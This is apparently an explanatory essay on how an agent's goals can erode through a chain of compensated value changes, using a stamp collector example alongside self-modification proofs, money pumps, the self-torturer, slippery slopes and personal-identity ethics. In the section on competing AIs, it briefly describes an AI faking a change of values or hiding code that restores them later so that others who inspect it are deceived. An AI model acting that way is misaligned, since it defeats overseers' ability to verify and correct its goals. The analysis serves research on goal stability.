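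Correct predictions at least protect the collector from a loss. If it refuses an offer, its values stay the same, so it can refuse the next one too. It will therefore accept only if it expects to do at least as well, on average and by its own values, as it would by refusing every offer. An incorrect prediction removes this protection. A collector may take one step believing that its successors will stop there, and each successor may believe the same about those that follow. They then end up where the naive collector does. Strotz mentions the drinker's version of this, "the next one is the last one."

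A sophisticated collector that refuses the first offer misses a gain that a resolute one would get. It would even give most of an item to anyone who could stop its successors from accepting a second offer, since it could then safely accept the first. *The feasibility of resolute choice* (2012), the online edition of a chapter from McClennen's 1990 book, describes an entrepreneur who sells this sort of service for a modest fee. A sophisticated agent will hire the entrepreneur, although it could do better in every outcome by doing the job itself for free, as a resolute agent does.

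Strotz would have disagreed, because he thought it was not rational to keep following a plan merely because it looked best at an earlier date. This objection has some force against the resolute collector, since the collector at 0.49 would be giving up an item for values it no longer quite holds. Its resolve also has to survive the trades. A buyer that can alter the weight on stamps may also be able to alter the collector's willingness to honor old plans, and a collector that doesn't see the point of that willingness will sell it for little. A fence, such as the one Scott Alexander suggested for Gandhi, is one way to hold a plan in place.

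### Proofs that an agent will keep its utility function

The sophisticated collector closely resembles an agent in formal work on self-modifying AI. Everitt and colleagues compare three agents that can choose their next utility function along with each action. The agents differ in which utility function they use to score the future and which policy they expect to follow. A policy is a rule that picks an action based on everything that has happened so far.

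| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects later actions to follow | Attitude to self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | its present or its future policy (the result is the same) | seeks it |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | indifferent |
| Realistic | its present utility function | the policy it will have after any changes | avoids harmful changes |

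The first premise of the chain, that the current agent judges an offer by its own utility function, does not hold for the hedonistic agent. Such an agent would exploit the bug in the chess program.

The ignorant agent uses its own utility function but doesn't realize that a successor with different values will act differently. It therefore expects to lose nothing from a value change and may modify itself by accident. The third premise, that each offer includes a benefit large enough to outweigh the loss, fails for this agent because it would accept without one. A buyer could turn an ignorant stamp collector into a pen collector in one trade by offering a single stamp.

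The realistic agent violates the fourth premise because it accounts for what all its successors will do, including any further changes they make to themselves. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the agent starts with a policy that is optimal under its initial utility function, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimal actions under that function. They conclude that the option to self-modify is harmless if and only if an agent foresees what a modification will lead to and scores that future by its current utility function.

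Since the result doesn't cover changes the agent is compensated for, a realistic agent may still trade with the buyer. The sophisticated collector is realistic in this sense, and it accepts the tenth offer. It will accept all ten if the buyer gives it 39 items for each. Because it foresees the later offers, its price reflects the whole change rather than each step separately.

Payments also affect which changes are harmless. Lowering the weight on stamps from 1 to 0.51 is harmless in the model, but not if a buyer will come later.

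Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved by contradiction that an agent of the realistic kind will not modify itself. If switching to another policy had strictly higher expected utility than keeping the present one, the new policy would have to make a better choice than the old one after at least one possible observation. But the old policy, by definition, already makes the best choice available at that point, including the choice of which policy to use next. So no other policy can have higher expected utility.

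Hibbard assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, the same condition that keeps Strotz's planner from changing her mind. He also assumes that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement, since it would otherwise have no reason to make the effort. Everitt and colleagues drop the second assumption and show that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes even if it breaks ties arbitrarily, whereas Hibbard shows only that an optimal agent can leave itself unchanged.

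Hibbard's assumption that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program matters more for the stamp collector. In his framework, the environment and the agent affect each other only through the agent's observations and actions. But a buyer who pays for a value change normally wants to check that it has happened, which requires reading the program or something that reveals its contents. Hibbard's proof doesn't cover this case, or the case where the buyer makes the change directly by writing to the program.

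### Agents that make small mistakes

Real agents don't optimize perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that whether a nearly perfect agent is nearly as safe as a perfect one depends on the kind of imperfection. The paper uses the model of Everitt and colleagues, in which an agent scores between 0 and 1 at each time step and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. The highest possible total is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9.

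First they consider an agent that knows everything it needs to know but does not always choose the best action. Its choices bring it an expected total within some small amount ε of the best achievable. If it can modify itself, the value it can expect to lose from step *t* onward may be as large as

the smaller of ε/γ^(*t* − 1) and 1/(1 − γ)

The bound on the agent's loss grows exponentially with time, until it allows the agent to lose everything. From the first step, the agent discounts a loss at step *t* by γ^(*t* − 1), so a large loss in the distant future may count as only a small error. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the possible loss is about 0.26 at step 10, about 1 at step 23 and the maximum of 10 by step 45. An equally error-prone agent that couldn't modify itself would stay within 0.1 of the best at every step.

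To show that the bound is close to exact, Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that acts correctly up to a certain date and incorrectly forever after. At each step, it chooses as its successor the next policy in a fixed sequence that leads to this result. Measured from the first step with the agent's discounting, the eventual failure is negligible, since the total loss never exceeds ε. The failure is serious if the designers care about the later steps as much as the early ones and added the discount only to make the calculations easier. The bound describes the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical agent would do this badly.

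Agents with imperfect knowledge behave differently. Tětek and colleagues consider perfect optimizers with a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the environment or too low a discount factor. None of these errors leads to a loss that grows over time. Such an agent keeps choosing what is best according to its almost correct knowledge, and it chooses its successors in the same way, so it has no reason to let them get worse. If its utility function is off by at most ε at each step, it loses at most

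2ε/(1 − γ)

and if its beliefs are off by at most ε, it loses at most

2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

With γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.01, these come to 0.2 and about 1.65 out of a possible 10.

The naive stamp collector optimizes perfectly, and its only fault is not knowing that the buyer will make later offers. But the bound for this second, safer group doesn't protect it, because the bound is useful only when the error is small. Tětek and colleagues measure an error in beliefs as the largest difference, over all sets of next observations, between the probability the agent assigns and the true probability. A collector that gives a 1 percent chance to an offer that is certain to come has an error of 0.99. With γ = 0.9, the bound reaches the maximum loss of 10 at an error of about 0.11, so it guarantees nothing for larger errors.

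The buyer also doesn't fit the model, because Tětek and colleagues keep Everitt and colleagues' assumption, which rules out payment for value changes. In the ten-visit example, the collector has the same false belief at each offer, but judged by its starting values, it is 1 item ahead after one trade, 2 behind after two, 9 behind after three and 170 behind after ten.

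## How the chain differs from money pumps, the self-torturer and slippery slopes

The naive collector likes each of its ten trades and still ends up 170 items worse off by its starting values. Philosophers and lawyers have studied other cases in which attractive steps lead to a bad outcome. The chain and these cases go wrong in different ways, so a defense that works in one can fail in another.

### Money pumps

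The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with an example set in 1955. An academic has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. She would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the pay is much higher. But she prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, and the full professorship to the associate one, because each step up brings more prestige for only slightly less money. The dean lets her swap contracts for a $20 bribe each time. After three swaps she has her original contract back and is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer her the same swaps again.

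Her preferences are cyclic, meaning she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The dean's offers are a *money pump*, a series of trades that takes money from someone with such preferences and returns them to where they began. A money-pump argument uses a case like this to show that a pattern of preferences is irrational. It describes a possible situation in which an otherwise rational agent with those preferences pays for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing the offers in advance.

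The academic's preferences never change, and Gustafsson holds preferences constant in all his cases. In the chain, preferences change with every trade but are consistent at every moment. Each collector scores outcomes with a single utility function, so it can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Omohundro expected capable systems to maximize expected utility because others can exploit those that don't. The chain shows that maximizing expected utility doesn't make an agent safe, because every collector does so, given what it believes, and the starting agent's goal is still lost.

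The academic could save most of her money by looking ahead, at least if the dean makes only these three offers. She can predict that she would pay at the third offer to get her old contract back, so accepting the second swap would leave her a full professor with less money. She prefers the assistant professorship to that, so she stops after the first swap.

The dean can exploit her by making his offers in a different order. He first asks for $20 to leave her contract alone. If she refuses, he will offer her the associate professorship for free, and if she refuses that too, the assistant professorship for free. She would accept the last offer, because she prefers an assistant professorship to a full one. Knowing this, she would accept the associate professorship at the second offer. Refusing to pay therefore leads to an associate professorship. She would rather be a full professor and $20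 poorer, so she pays to keep the contract she already has.

Foresight does not protect her from this pump, but consistent preferences would. For the stamp collector it is the other way round. Consistent preferences don't protect it, whereas a collector that correctly predicts the later offers never expects to do worse, by its own values, than if it had refused them all. Gustafsson also requires that the exploiter know nothing about the offers that the agent doesn't, since losing to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality. The naive collector loses because the buyer knows about the later offers and it does not. By this standard, its loss is no evidence that its values are irrational. (Gustafsson's terms differ slightly from those used here. He calls it "myopic" to judge each offer as if it were the only one, and "naive" to follow the plan that looks best without asking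 whether one will stick to it.)

One of Gustafsson's cases is closer to the chain. An exploiter makes an endless series of offers to an agent with consistent preferences. Accepting each offer looks like an improvement because it adds to the agent's money, but an agent that accepts them all has to give everything back and pay a penalty. Gustafsson argues that foresight solves this problem. If rationality required the agent to accept every offer, the agent could predict this at the start and would refuse the first one, which is a contradiction. The loss in this case comes from the penalty, without which the agent would only get richer, whereas the chain needs no penalty because its loss comes from the change in the agent's values.

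A buyer cannot turn the chain into a money pump just by leading the collector back to its starting values. Suppose the buyer takes the Case B collector from a weight of 0.99 on stamps down to 0.01 in 98 steps, and then back up again. The buyer has to increase the collector's resources by 4.7 percent in each direction, so the collector returns to its original values almost 10 percent richer.

To profit, the buyer also has to trade goods while the collector's values are different. For example, suppose a collector with linear values owns 90 stamps and can't make any more. It gives stamps a weight of 0.9 and pens 0.1. It expects to keep its 90 stamps whatever it values, so if it chooses naively, it will reverse the two weights in return for a token payment. The 90 stamps are now worth 90 × 0.1 = 9 units to it, so it exchanges them for 11 pens, worth 11 × 0.9 = 9.9. The buyer then makes another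 token payment to restore the old weights. The pens are now worth only 1.1 units to the collector, so it gives them up for 2 stamps, worth 1.8.

The collector has its original values again and 2 stamps instead of 90, although every trade was an improvement for the agent that made it. As with the academic, the agent at the end agrees that it has lost. An agent that has become a pen collector for good does not. (A trader who can merely predict a value change may be able to profit from it in much the same way.)

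### The self-torturer

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a case that looks even more like the chain. A man agrees to wear a device that runs an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may try out various settings, then must either stay where he was or move up by one for $10,000. He can never move down. He can't feel the difference between neighboring settings, so he always prefers the next one and the money. But at 1,000 he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would give it all back to return to 0.

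The self-torturer also takes small, well-paid steps that add up to something he would have refused at the start. But he wants the same things throughout, more money and less pain, and he regrets the result. The converted pen collector has no regrets and would demand payment from the buyer to be changed back.

The self-torturer's preferences are also cyclic, since he prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but prefers 0 to 1,000. Portmore notes in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?* that many theorists call these preferences irrational because they make him vulnerable to a money pump. If someone let him buy his way back to 0, he would pay everything he had earned and then be willing to start again.

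Quinn thought the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. He can find one by comparing settings that are far enough apart to feel different. If he looks only at every fiftieth setting, he may find that 300, with its $3 million, is better than every lower setting he compares it with, while 350 is clearly worse than one of them. He then plans to stop at 300, and does so even though 301 looks better once he gets there. This is a form of resolute choice. The stamp collector can plan in the same way, but its plan is harder to defend later because after several trades it has lost some of its interest in stamps, whereas the self-torturer at 300 still has all the concerns that led him to make his plan.

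White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects that plans can't be the whole answer. Suppose the self-torturer never makes a plan, assumes he will stop before the pain gets too bad, and then takes the money every week until he reaches setting 1,000. He hasn't broken any plan, but he has surely made a mistake. White attributes the mistake to a shifting baseline, because the self-torturer compares each setting only with the one just before it, when he should compare it with all the settings he could have chosen. On White's view, he should move up only if the move could have been part of a plan that was reasonable to adopt at the beginning, whether or not he adopted one.

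The naive collector's baseline also shifts, because it compares each offer with its situation after the last trade. It could follow White's rule by working out what the starting agent would have planned. But the self-torturer has one set of preferences that determines which plans are reasonable, while the collector must choose between the starting agent's values and its current ones. White's rule doesn't determine which to use. If the collector uses its current values after each trade, the baseline keeps shifting.

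Portmore considers whether the self-torturer should take the first step, from setting 0 to setting 1. It seems he should, because he could stop at 1 and would prefer that to staying at 0. But if he would carry on to 1,000, it seems he should stay at 0. The naive collector reasons in the first way, because it assumes no more trades will follow, and the sophisticated collector reasons in the second. Portmore rejects both answers. He thinks that from some settings the self-torturer could advance only by responding badly to his reasons, and that nobody ought to do something they can do only in that way. This argument helps little with the chain, because if an agent's reasons come from its present utility function, the collector responds to them well at every step.

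In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman try to explain why the same step can be fine by itself and wrong as part of a series. They imagine Barry, whose bad back hurts as much as one of the higher settings on the self-torturer's dial. Experimenters offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse. Accepting seems permissible, even if he should have stopped at that level of pain when turning the dial.

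They explain the difference through vague projects, such as writing a book or living a fairly pain-free life. Such a project requires many actions of some kind, but no particular one is necessary. A rational person has to do enough to succeed, and may sometimes work on the project even when something else would be better at that moment. So the self-torturer must refuse the money at some point, and may do so at a setting where accepting looks better. White finds this explanation incomplete, because someone writing an article in an office near a leaking nuclear plant should go home and finish it there, even though typing in the office is also part of a vague project.

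Gandhi's pacifism looks like a vague project, because no single pill ends it. If so, 95%-Gandhi can rationally refuse the sixth pill even though its effect is small. But he can rationally refuse only for the sake of the project, which matters less to him after each pill, and eventually he won't want to refuse. The stamp collector's problem doesn't depend on vagueness, because its weights are exact numbers and it can calculate what it will lose at each step.

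The naive collector most resembles a character Tenenbaum and Raffman call the amnesiac self-torturer. He can't remember the earlier steps, thinks his pain comes from an accident, and has no reason to expect another offer. He seems reasonable every time he turns the dial, even though he ends up in agony. The naive collector doesn't expect another offer either, but it may remember all its earlier trades.

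### Why some step must fail for the self-torturer but not for the collector

Other philosophers deny that the self-torturer's preferences are rational. If 1,000 steps do more harm than $10 million does good, the average step does more harm than $10,000 does good, so at least one step is not worth taking.

Tenenbaum and Raffman report Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy's explanation of how a step can harm the self-torturer even if he can't feel it. Suppose he tries the settings many times in different orders and records how he describes each one. He might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3 percent of the time and the next 96 percent of the time, and otherwise call them "moderately painful." This would be evidence that the second setting hurts a little more on average. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that he may care only about how he feels right now. They add that the approach gives odd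 results for a smoker if every cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. Each choice is then identical, so a smoker with stable preferences would have to smoke either every cigarette or none.

In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson compares the self-torturer puzzle to the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains does. Most theories of vagueness conclude that some grain makes the difference, although nobody can say which. Elson gives the self-torturer a precise utility function in which each payment is worth 5 units and the pain grows by about a third with every setting. His total utility rises until setting 10 and then falls, and by setting 16 he is worse off than at the start. A real person's preferences are less exact, so the best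 stopping point is a range of settings with blurry edges rather than a single setting. Elson sets aside the case where the steps are truly imperceptible, which he thinks is a problem for every view.

This reply does not solve the chain. Write *x*₀ for the starting situation, *x*₁ for the situation after one step, and so on. If a single utility function *u* scores them all, the gains from the individual steps add up to the gain from the whole series:

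[*u*(*x*₁) − *u*(*x*₀)] + [*u*(*x*₂) − *u*(*x*₁)] + … + [*u*(*x*ₙ) − *u*(*x*ₙ₋₁)] = *u*(*x*ₙ) − *u*(*x*₀)

The terms in the middle cancel, so if the total is negative, at least one step must be negative as well. In the chain, a different utility function scores each step. The terms don't cancel, and every step can be positive although the starting agent scores the whole series as a loss. The ten trades that began at a weight of 0.5, each with a payment of 3 items, show this:

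| Trade | Gain to the collector that accepts it | Gain by the starting agent's values |
|---|---|---|
| First | about 1 item | 1 |
| Second | about 1 item | −3 |
| Third | about 1 item | −7 |
| Tenth | about 1 item | −35 |
| All ten | | −170 |

Every trade after the first is a loss by the starting agent's values. But by then the starting agent is no longer making the decisions, and the collectors that are would find no mistake in their calculations, however often they checked.

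### Slippery slopes in law and politics

*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) defines a slippery slope as any case in which decision A, which you may like, materially increases the chance that others will later make decision B, which you oppose. The steps don't have to be small, and B doesn't have to be a larger version of A.

His main example is the fear that gun registration will lead to confiscation. He lists several ways this could happen:

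- Registration may change attitudes, so that people come to see owning a gun as a privilege the government grants rather than a right.
- People may ignore registration because it is a small change, and then ignore the next small change too.
- A victory for supporters of gun control may give them political momentum.
- If registration is a nuisance, fewer people will buy guns, which leaves fewer voters who oppose confiscation.
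- The government will know whose houses to search, which makes confiscation cheaper.
- The register may supply the legal grounds for those searches.

Volokh himself finds only the last two fairly plausible in the case of guns.

The attitude-changing slope is the most like the chain. By the time someone proposes B, people have come to approve of it, as the pen collector approves of pens. But their values may not have changed. People often take the existence of a law as evidence that what it does is acceptable, and in that case the law has changed their beliefs. If they later learned that legislators had passed it for bad reasons, they might change their minds again. The pen collector, however, would still want pens whatever it learned about the buyer.

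When people ignore small changes, their values can stay the same. They may be too busy to fight over a minor rule, or afraid of looking petty or extreme. After enough minor rules, they live under a policy they still dislike, much as the self-torturer ends up in pain he still hates. The stamp collector, by contrast, calculates what it would lose from every small change and receives at least that much in return, so paying closer attention to each offer would not help it.

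The first trade in Case A works much like the slippery slope on which one step makes the next easier. Moving the pure stamp collector's weight from 1 to 0.51 doesn't change what it makes, but the number of stamps needed to get it to switch to pens falls from 100 to about 4. A gun register, however, makes confiscation easier to carry out even if nobody's values change, whereas the collector needs fewer stamps only because its values have changed.

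Volokh argues that slippery slopes would be unlikely if voters were fully rational, had unlimited time for politics and had single-peaked preferences, meaning that each voter has a favorite policy and likes others less the further they are from it. If such voters oppose confiscation today, they will oppose it tomorrow, with or without registration. The argument assumes that their preferences don't change. The collector in Case B also has single-peaked preferences over mixes of stamps and pens, but it still slides because each trade changes its favorite mix.

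A legislator who worries about a slippery slope has to predict what other people will do after A passes. The sophisticated collector also predicts its successors' choices, and it can suffer from what Volokh calls the slippery slope inefficiency, in which people reject a beneficial A because they fear it will lead to B. The collector that refuses every offer because it can't trust its successors to stop after one misses the chance to gain an item. Volokh suggests that constitutional rights can help, because voters who know that the courts will never allow a total ban can safely support a small restriction. Such a right works like a fence, except that it is enforced by the courts rather than by the voters whose attitudes may shift.

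### Competition in place of a buyer

Changes like these can also happen without a buyer, as in Miller and colleagues' story of thousands of competing machines. Their argument depends on other agents being able to observe a machine's values at least partly.

Miller and colleagues argue that an AI can gain by changing its utility function if others respond to the function itself. Otherwise, if a new utility function would make an AI that wants paperclips behave in a way that produced more of them, the AI could simply adopt that behavior and keep its values. They imagine a villain who can scan the AI's values and will shoot it unless those values change, so behaving differently won't satisfy him. The stamp collector is in the same position because the buyer pays for the change in its values, not for pens.

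An AI might reveal its values by showing others its code, or by letting a trusted program inspect the code and report only the utility function. Its actions also tend to reveal its values. The AI would do better to fake a change of values than to really change, or to hide code that restores the old values later, so others will look for evidence that is hard to fake. After a real change, the AI has its own reason to search for such hidden code, because it wants to keep its new values and its earlier self may have planned to bring the old ones back.

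Miller and colleagues then assume that many AIs compete for limited resources they need to survive, that an AI slightly less competitive than its neighbors dies, that all the AIs have the same technology, and that they do not coordinate to reduce the competition. Each day, every AI meets another at random, and the two play a game in which both can gain by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. They can rely on each other only if their utility functions show that they intend to cooperate with anyone who intends the same.

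Let *p* be the share of its utility function that an AI devotes to influencing others in this way, which leaves 1 − *p* for its original goals. A higher *p* brings the AI more resources, because others would rather have an ally that devotes 51 percent of its utility function to not betraying friends than one that devotes 50 percent. Once one AI moves to 51 percent, its neighbors have to follow or die. When they have caught up, no AI has an advantage, and moving to 52 percent becomes attractive. If many of the AIs are struggling to survive, this continues until *p* is close to 1. Miller and colleagues compare the result to an industry in which competition eliminates all profit.

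The stamp collector keeps what the buyer pays it. Here, each AI loses its advantage once the others catch up, but its values stay changed.

Foresight doesn't help much either. Correct predictions protect a stamp collector because it can refuse an offer and go on collecting stamps, but an AI that refuses to raise *p* dies and makes no more paperclips. Even if the AI foresees the whole race, taking part serves its original values better than refusing, as long as it can expect to make some paperclips that way. Under this much competition, the chain no longer depends on its fourth premise, that the current agent ignores later offers.

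It may not require agents to change their values. If each AI kept its own *p* for life, those with a low *p* would die and the average *p* would still rise. An observer who looked only at the population could not easily tell this from a chain of voluntary changes, although no agent would have given up anything.

The AIs would all keep more of their original goals if they agreed to a maximum *p* well below 1. Partial observability makes such an agreement easier to enforce, since others may notice a violation. But an AI might still cheat by revealing a change to only one neighbor. The second assumption, that a slight disadvantage is fatal, is also very strong. An AI that could survive a slight disadvantage could accept fewer resources and keep more of its goal. Miller and colleagues say that an AI far more powerful than everyone around it would have little reason to change its values.

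Even if all four assumptions hold, the AIs need not end up with the same values. Miller and colleagues suggest in their January 2020 preprint that one utility function might be best near a black hole and another in the empty space between galaxies. The best utility function could also depend on which ones other AIs have. If aggressive AIs win disputes with passive ones but waste resources fighting each other, a stable population will contain both. In the version they published that December, they stress that convergence is only a possibility.

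The published version also describes a process that counteracts the loss of the original goals. AIs that form a lasting coalition may each adopt some of the others' values, so when one gives up some of its interest in paperclips, another gains some. By the end of the story, the former paperclip maximizer controls so much that it still devotes an enormous amount to paperclips, and almost every other AI cares about them a little too.

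## From whose standpoint the final values are a loss

After the 98 trades in Case B, the collector makes mostly pens, which the starting agent would consider as bad as losing about 99 percent of its resources. The final agent would consider the original arrangement just as bad, because by its weights the 9,900 stamps and 100 pens that the collector used to make are worth only as much as resources for 111 items that it could spend as it liked. Both calculations are correct, and neither utility function determines which agent's judgment should prevail.

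People face the same difficulty. In a note to *Big Decisions* (2006), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit mentions a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring as parents. He eventually had a child, became boring just as he had feared, and was happy. She asks who is to judge whether he chose well, and on whose behalf.

### The values held at the time of choice

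The usual rule in decision theory is that an agent should use the values it holds when it chooses, and the collector has judged every offer this way. On this view, past values don't count in their own right. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, quotes Richard Brandt, who thought it strange to decide partly on the basis of what one wanted ten years ago. R. M. Hare gave the example of a young classicist who unexpectedly receives an offer to drive trains, which he had longed to do as a small boy. The old ambition seems to give him no reason to accept.

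If only present values count, the chain is a loss to the starting agent and a gain to the final agent, and nobody is left to object after the last trade. The two judgments are compatible because they guide different choices. The starting agent should prevent the chain if it can foresee it, and the final agent should resist anyone who tries to reverse it.

Others may still have to choose on behalf of someone who has changed. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, asks whether people who make decisions for someone with dementia should consider that person's former values or only their present perspective. If a friend of the stamp collector found it making pens and could change it back, the friend would face a similar question.

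Pettigrew discusses a case that seems to show past values matter. Bill has been an atheist all his life and has always valued facing death without religion. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. Many people feel that he shouldn't call one, but Pettigrew doubts that Bill's values have changed. More likely, fear is tempting him to act against values he still holds. Brenda, by contrast, converts after seeing Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is fatally injured on the way home. Her wish for a priest seems reasonable. The converted stamp collector is like Brenda. It no longer loves stamps, so it isn't acting against its values when it chooses pens.

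Relying on present values looks worse when a choice mainly affects a later self. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Erik can pay an extra £50 into his pension scheme and receive a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love it now, but probably won't by then. If only his present taste for roller coasters counts, he should pay. But Erik's tastes will probably change whatever he does, whereas a stamp collector that refuses every offer never becomes a pen collector that could be disappointed by the refusal.

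### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew treats a person as something like a company whose members are the person's selves at different times. The current self runs the company for a while and should act on behalf of all of them. It can rely on its own beliefs, because every self wants to get the facts right and the current one has made its best attempt. But if it relied only on its own values, the other selves would have a complaint. It should therefore average their values:

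value of an option = sum over possible futures of (probability of the future given the option × weighted average of the scores that the selves in that future give it)

The weights add up to 1.

Suppose the collector in Case B foresees the whole chain and counts only two selves, the present one and the one that will exist after the last offer, with their scores on the same scale. If it refuses, both selves get the mix they like best. If it accepts, the later self gets its favorite mix and 4.7 percent more resources, a gain of about 0.046 in log resources, while the present self loses about 4.46. Accepting raises the weighted average of their scores only if the present self has less than about 1 percent of the weight, so Pettigrew's rule otherwise favors refusing.

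The final agent's contentment makes little difference because the later self would have been about as content if nothing had changed. Pettigrew makes a similar point about people who reason "I'll be glad I did it." In one example, Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would avoid that risk. She would love either child enough to be glad she had that one, so her future gladness doesn't favor conceiving now. Her present preference decides the matter, and she should wait.

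In the same way, a pure pen collector is glad it was converted because it compares its 100 pens with the zero it would otherwise have. Pettigrew's rule instead compares its satisfaction with pens to the satisfaction a stamp collector would have taken in stamps. In a paper on nudges, Pettigrew discusses L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein's related worry that people may approve of a nudge afterward only because it changed their values. The same worry applies when a buyer defends the conversion by pointing out that the pen collector is happy with it.

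Pettigrew's rule gives a stranger result when the new goal is easier to satisfy. Suppose the pure stamp collector in Case A could make 300 pens with the resources for 100 stamps. The collector scores converting for nothing in return at 0, while its successor would score it at 300. With equal weights the average is 150, more than the 100 from refusing, so under the rule the collector should convert.

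Pettigrew finds this kind of result natural where only taste is involved. Suppose one menu offers lemon sorbet and a pill that makes you love it, and the other offers chocolate ice cream and a pill that makes you hate it. You should choose the sorbet, even if both pills would leave you liking chocolate better than lemon. But the stamp collector wants stamps to exist, not to be pleased with whatever it makes, and Gandhi would hardly be comforted to learn that the murderer he would become would enjoy killing. A buyer could also give the successor very high scores for pens. Whether these should count depends on how one compares scores between selves, to which Pettigrew devotes a chapter. He also allows giving less weight to selves whose values are far from one's own. In the example with 300 pens, refusing scores higher if the present self has more than two-thirds of the weight.

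The recommendation can also depend on how someone describes the options. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a person is deciding whether to adopt a girl, Sophie. If he describes the outcome simply as becoming her parent, adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If he distinguishes between Sophie turning out to be an introvert and an extrovert, adopting scores 0. Pettigrew's remedy is to include every detail that any of the agent's selves would care about. A pure stamp collector would therefore have to include pens in its descriptions from the beginning, although it doesn't care about them.

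The weights depend on how closely two selves are connected. Pettigrew considers whether one made sacrifices that benefited the other, how many memories and beliefs they share, and how similar their values are. Sacrifice matters most for the starting agent, because it can give that agent a claim on successors that no longer share its values. Blandine, for example, spent years preparing to be a musician, giving up time with her friends to practice and to study so that she could support herself. Then her values changed completely, and she now wants to take up a university place in physics that she owes to those efforts. Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give her old values some weight. He also defends a stronger principle, that a self which has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by its past selves must give their values some weight.

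Robert Nozick objected to principles of this kind by arguing that you can't throw books into people's houses and then demand payment. Pettigrew replies that an obligation can exist even if nobody may enforce it. He imagines a group in which only one person at a time can make decisions, and the role passes from member to member. Whoever holds the role should consider what the others want, even if they have done nothing for that person. The power to decide passes between a person's selves in much the same way.

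A modest weight on the past would make a large difference to the chain. Suppose each collector in Case B gives 20 percent of the weight to the starting agent and the rest to itself. Because the scores are logarithmic, averaging the two utility functions simply averages their weights on stamps. When the buyer has reduced the collector's own weight to 0.01, it acts on a weight of

0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.206

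With resources for 10,000 items, it makes 2,060 stamps instead of 100. The starting agent would still consider this equivalent to losing about 78 percent of its resources, down from 99 percent. It is less clear that the collector owes its past this much. If the starting agent went without things to build up the resources its successors spend on pens, it has a claim like that of Blandine's earlier selves. But by its own values, it sacrificed nothing in the first trade, because the payment covered its loss.

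If an agent always gives extra weight to its current self, its preferences will shift as its values do. Pettigrew accepts that this makes it exploitable. Someone who pays for a ticket to *Hamilton* in the morning, and pays again in the afternoon to swap it for *In the Heights*, has paid for a ticket he could have had for free. Pettigrew denies that this makes him irrational. Different preferences would have served him better with these tickets, but none would serve him better in every situation by both his morning and his afternoon standards. Giving all his selves fixed, equal weight would prevent the exploitation, but he would then have to act for selves decades away whose concerns mean little to him. If Pettigrew is right, the starting agent can condemn the chain of trades without showing that any collector in it was irrational.

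### Whether consent makes the change legitimate

The man who became a boring parent might feel differently if someone had drugged him into it. How a change came about can matter even when the resulting values are the same.

Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, argues that people's values are malleable. Nobody is born with a view on everything they will ever encounter, so when they meet something truly new, they have to form values they did not have before. Ammann distinguishes three kinds of change:

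- **Replacement:** Anna stops eating meat because she has come to value animals differently.
- **Development:** Bob, who already values courage, comes to value compassion as well.
- **Refinement:** Clara used to think honesty meant not saying false things, and now thinks it also rules out other kinds of deception.

One objection is that only instrumental values change. Ammann accepts that some values are more deeply rooted than others, but finds it implausible that children already hold, in some hidden form, every value they will have as adults.

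The stamp collector's first trades look like development, because it gains some interest in pens and still cares mostly about stamps. But its weights have to add up to 1, so any weight added to pens is taken from stamps. After enough of these trades, the collector's original value has been replaced.

*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that the legitimacy of a value change depends on the process that produced it, not on whether the new values are good. Suppose two people come to love jazz. The first goes to concerts because he suspects he is missing something, and he could stop at any time. The second joins a cult that drugs and manipulates its members until they love jazz. They end up with the same taste, but only the first was in control of how he acquired it. Someone who comes to love jazz because a website keeps recommending videos about it falls somewhere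 in between.

The stamp collector seems closer to the concertgoer than to the cult member. The buyer doesn't drug the collector or lie about the terms of an offer, and the collector can always refuse. But the starting agent agreed only to lower its weight on stamps from 0.99 to 0.98, and the agents that agreed to the later changes already had different values. Although an agent agreed to each step, none agreed to the whole change, from 0.99 to 0.01 for 470 items, and the starting agent would have refused it.

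The collector's ability to refuse any offer is also less of a safeguard than it seems, because each trade leaves it with less reason to protect its stamps. The chain counts as legitimate if the agent only has to remain able to refuse, but at some point it fails if the agent must still be able to refuse for the reasons it had at the start. Even judging the process therefore requires deciding whether the agent's original reasons or its later ones count.

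Whether the starting agent knew what was coming makes a clearer difference. The sophisticated collector that takes all ten offers at 39 items each ends up about 190 items ahead by its starting values, so the starting agent has agreed to the result as well as the first step. The naive collector that accepts 3 items each time has not agreed to the result, and a buyer who doesn't mention the later offers is exploiting its ignorance. Foresight isn't enough if refusing is too dangerous, as it is for Miller and colleagues' competing machines. Consent at every step therefore seems to make a chain legitimate only if the starting agent could see where it led and could safely refuse.

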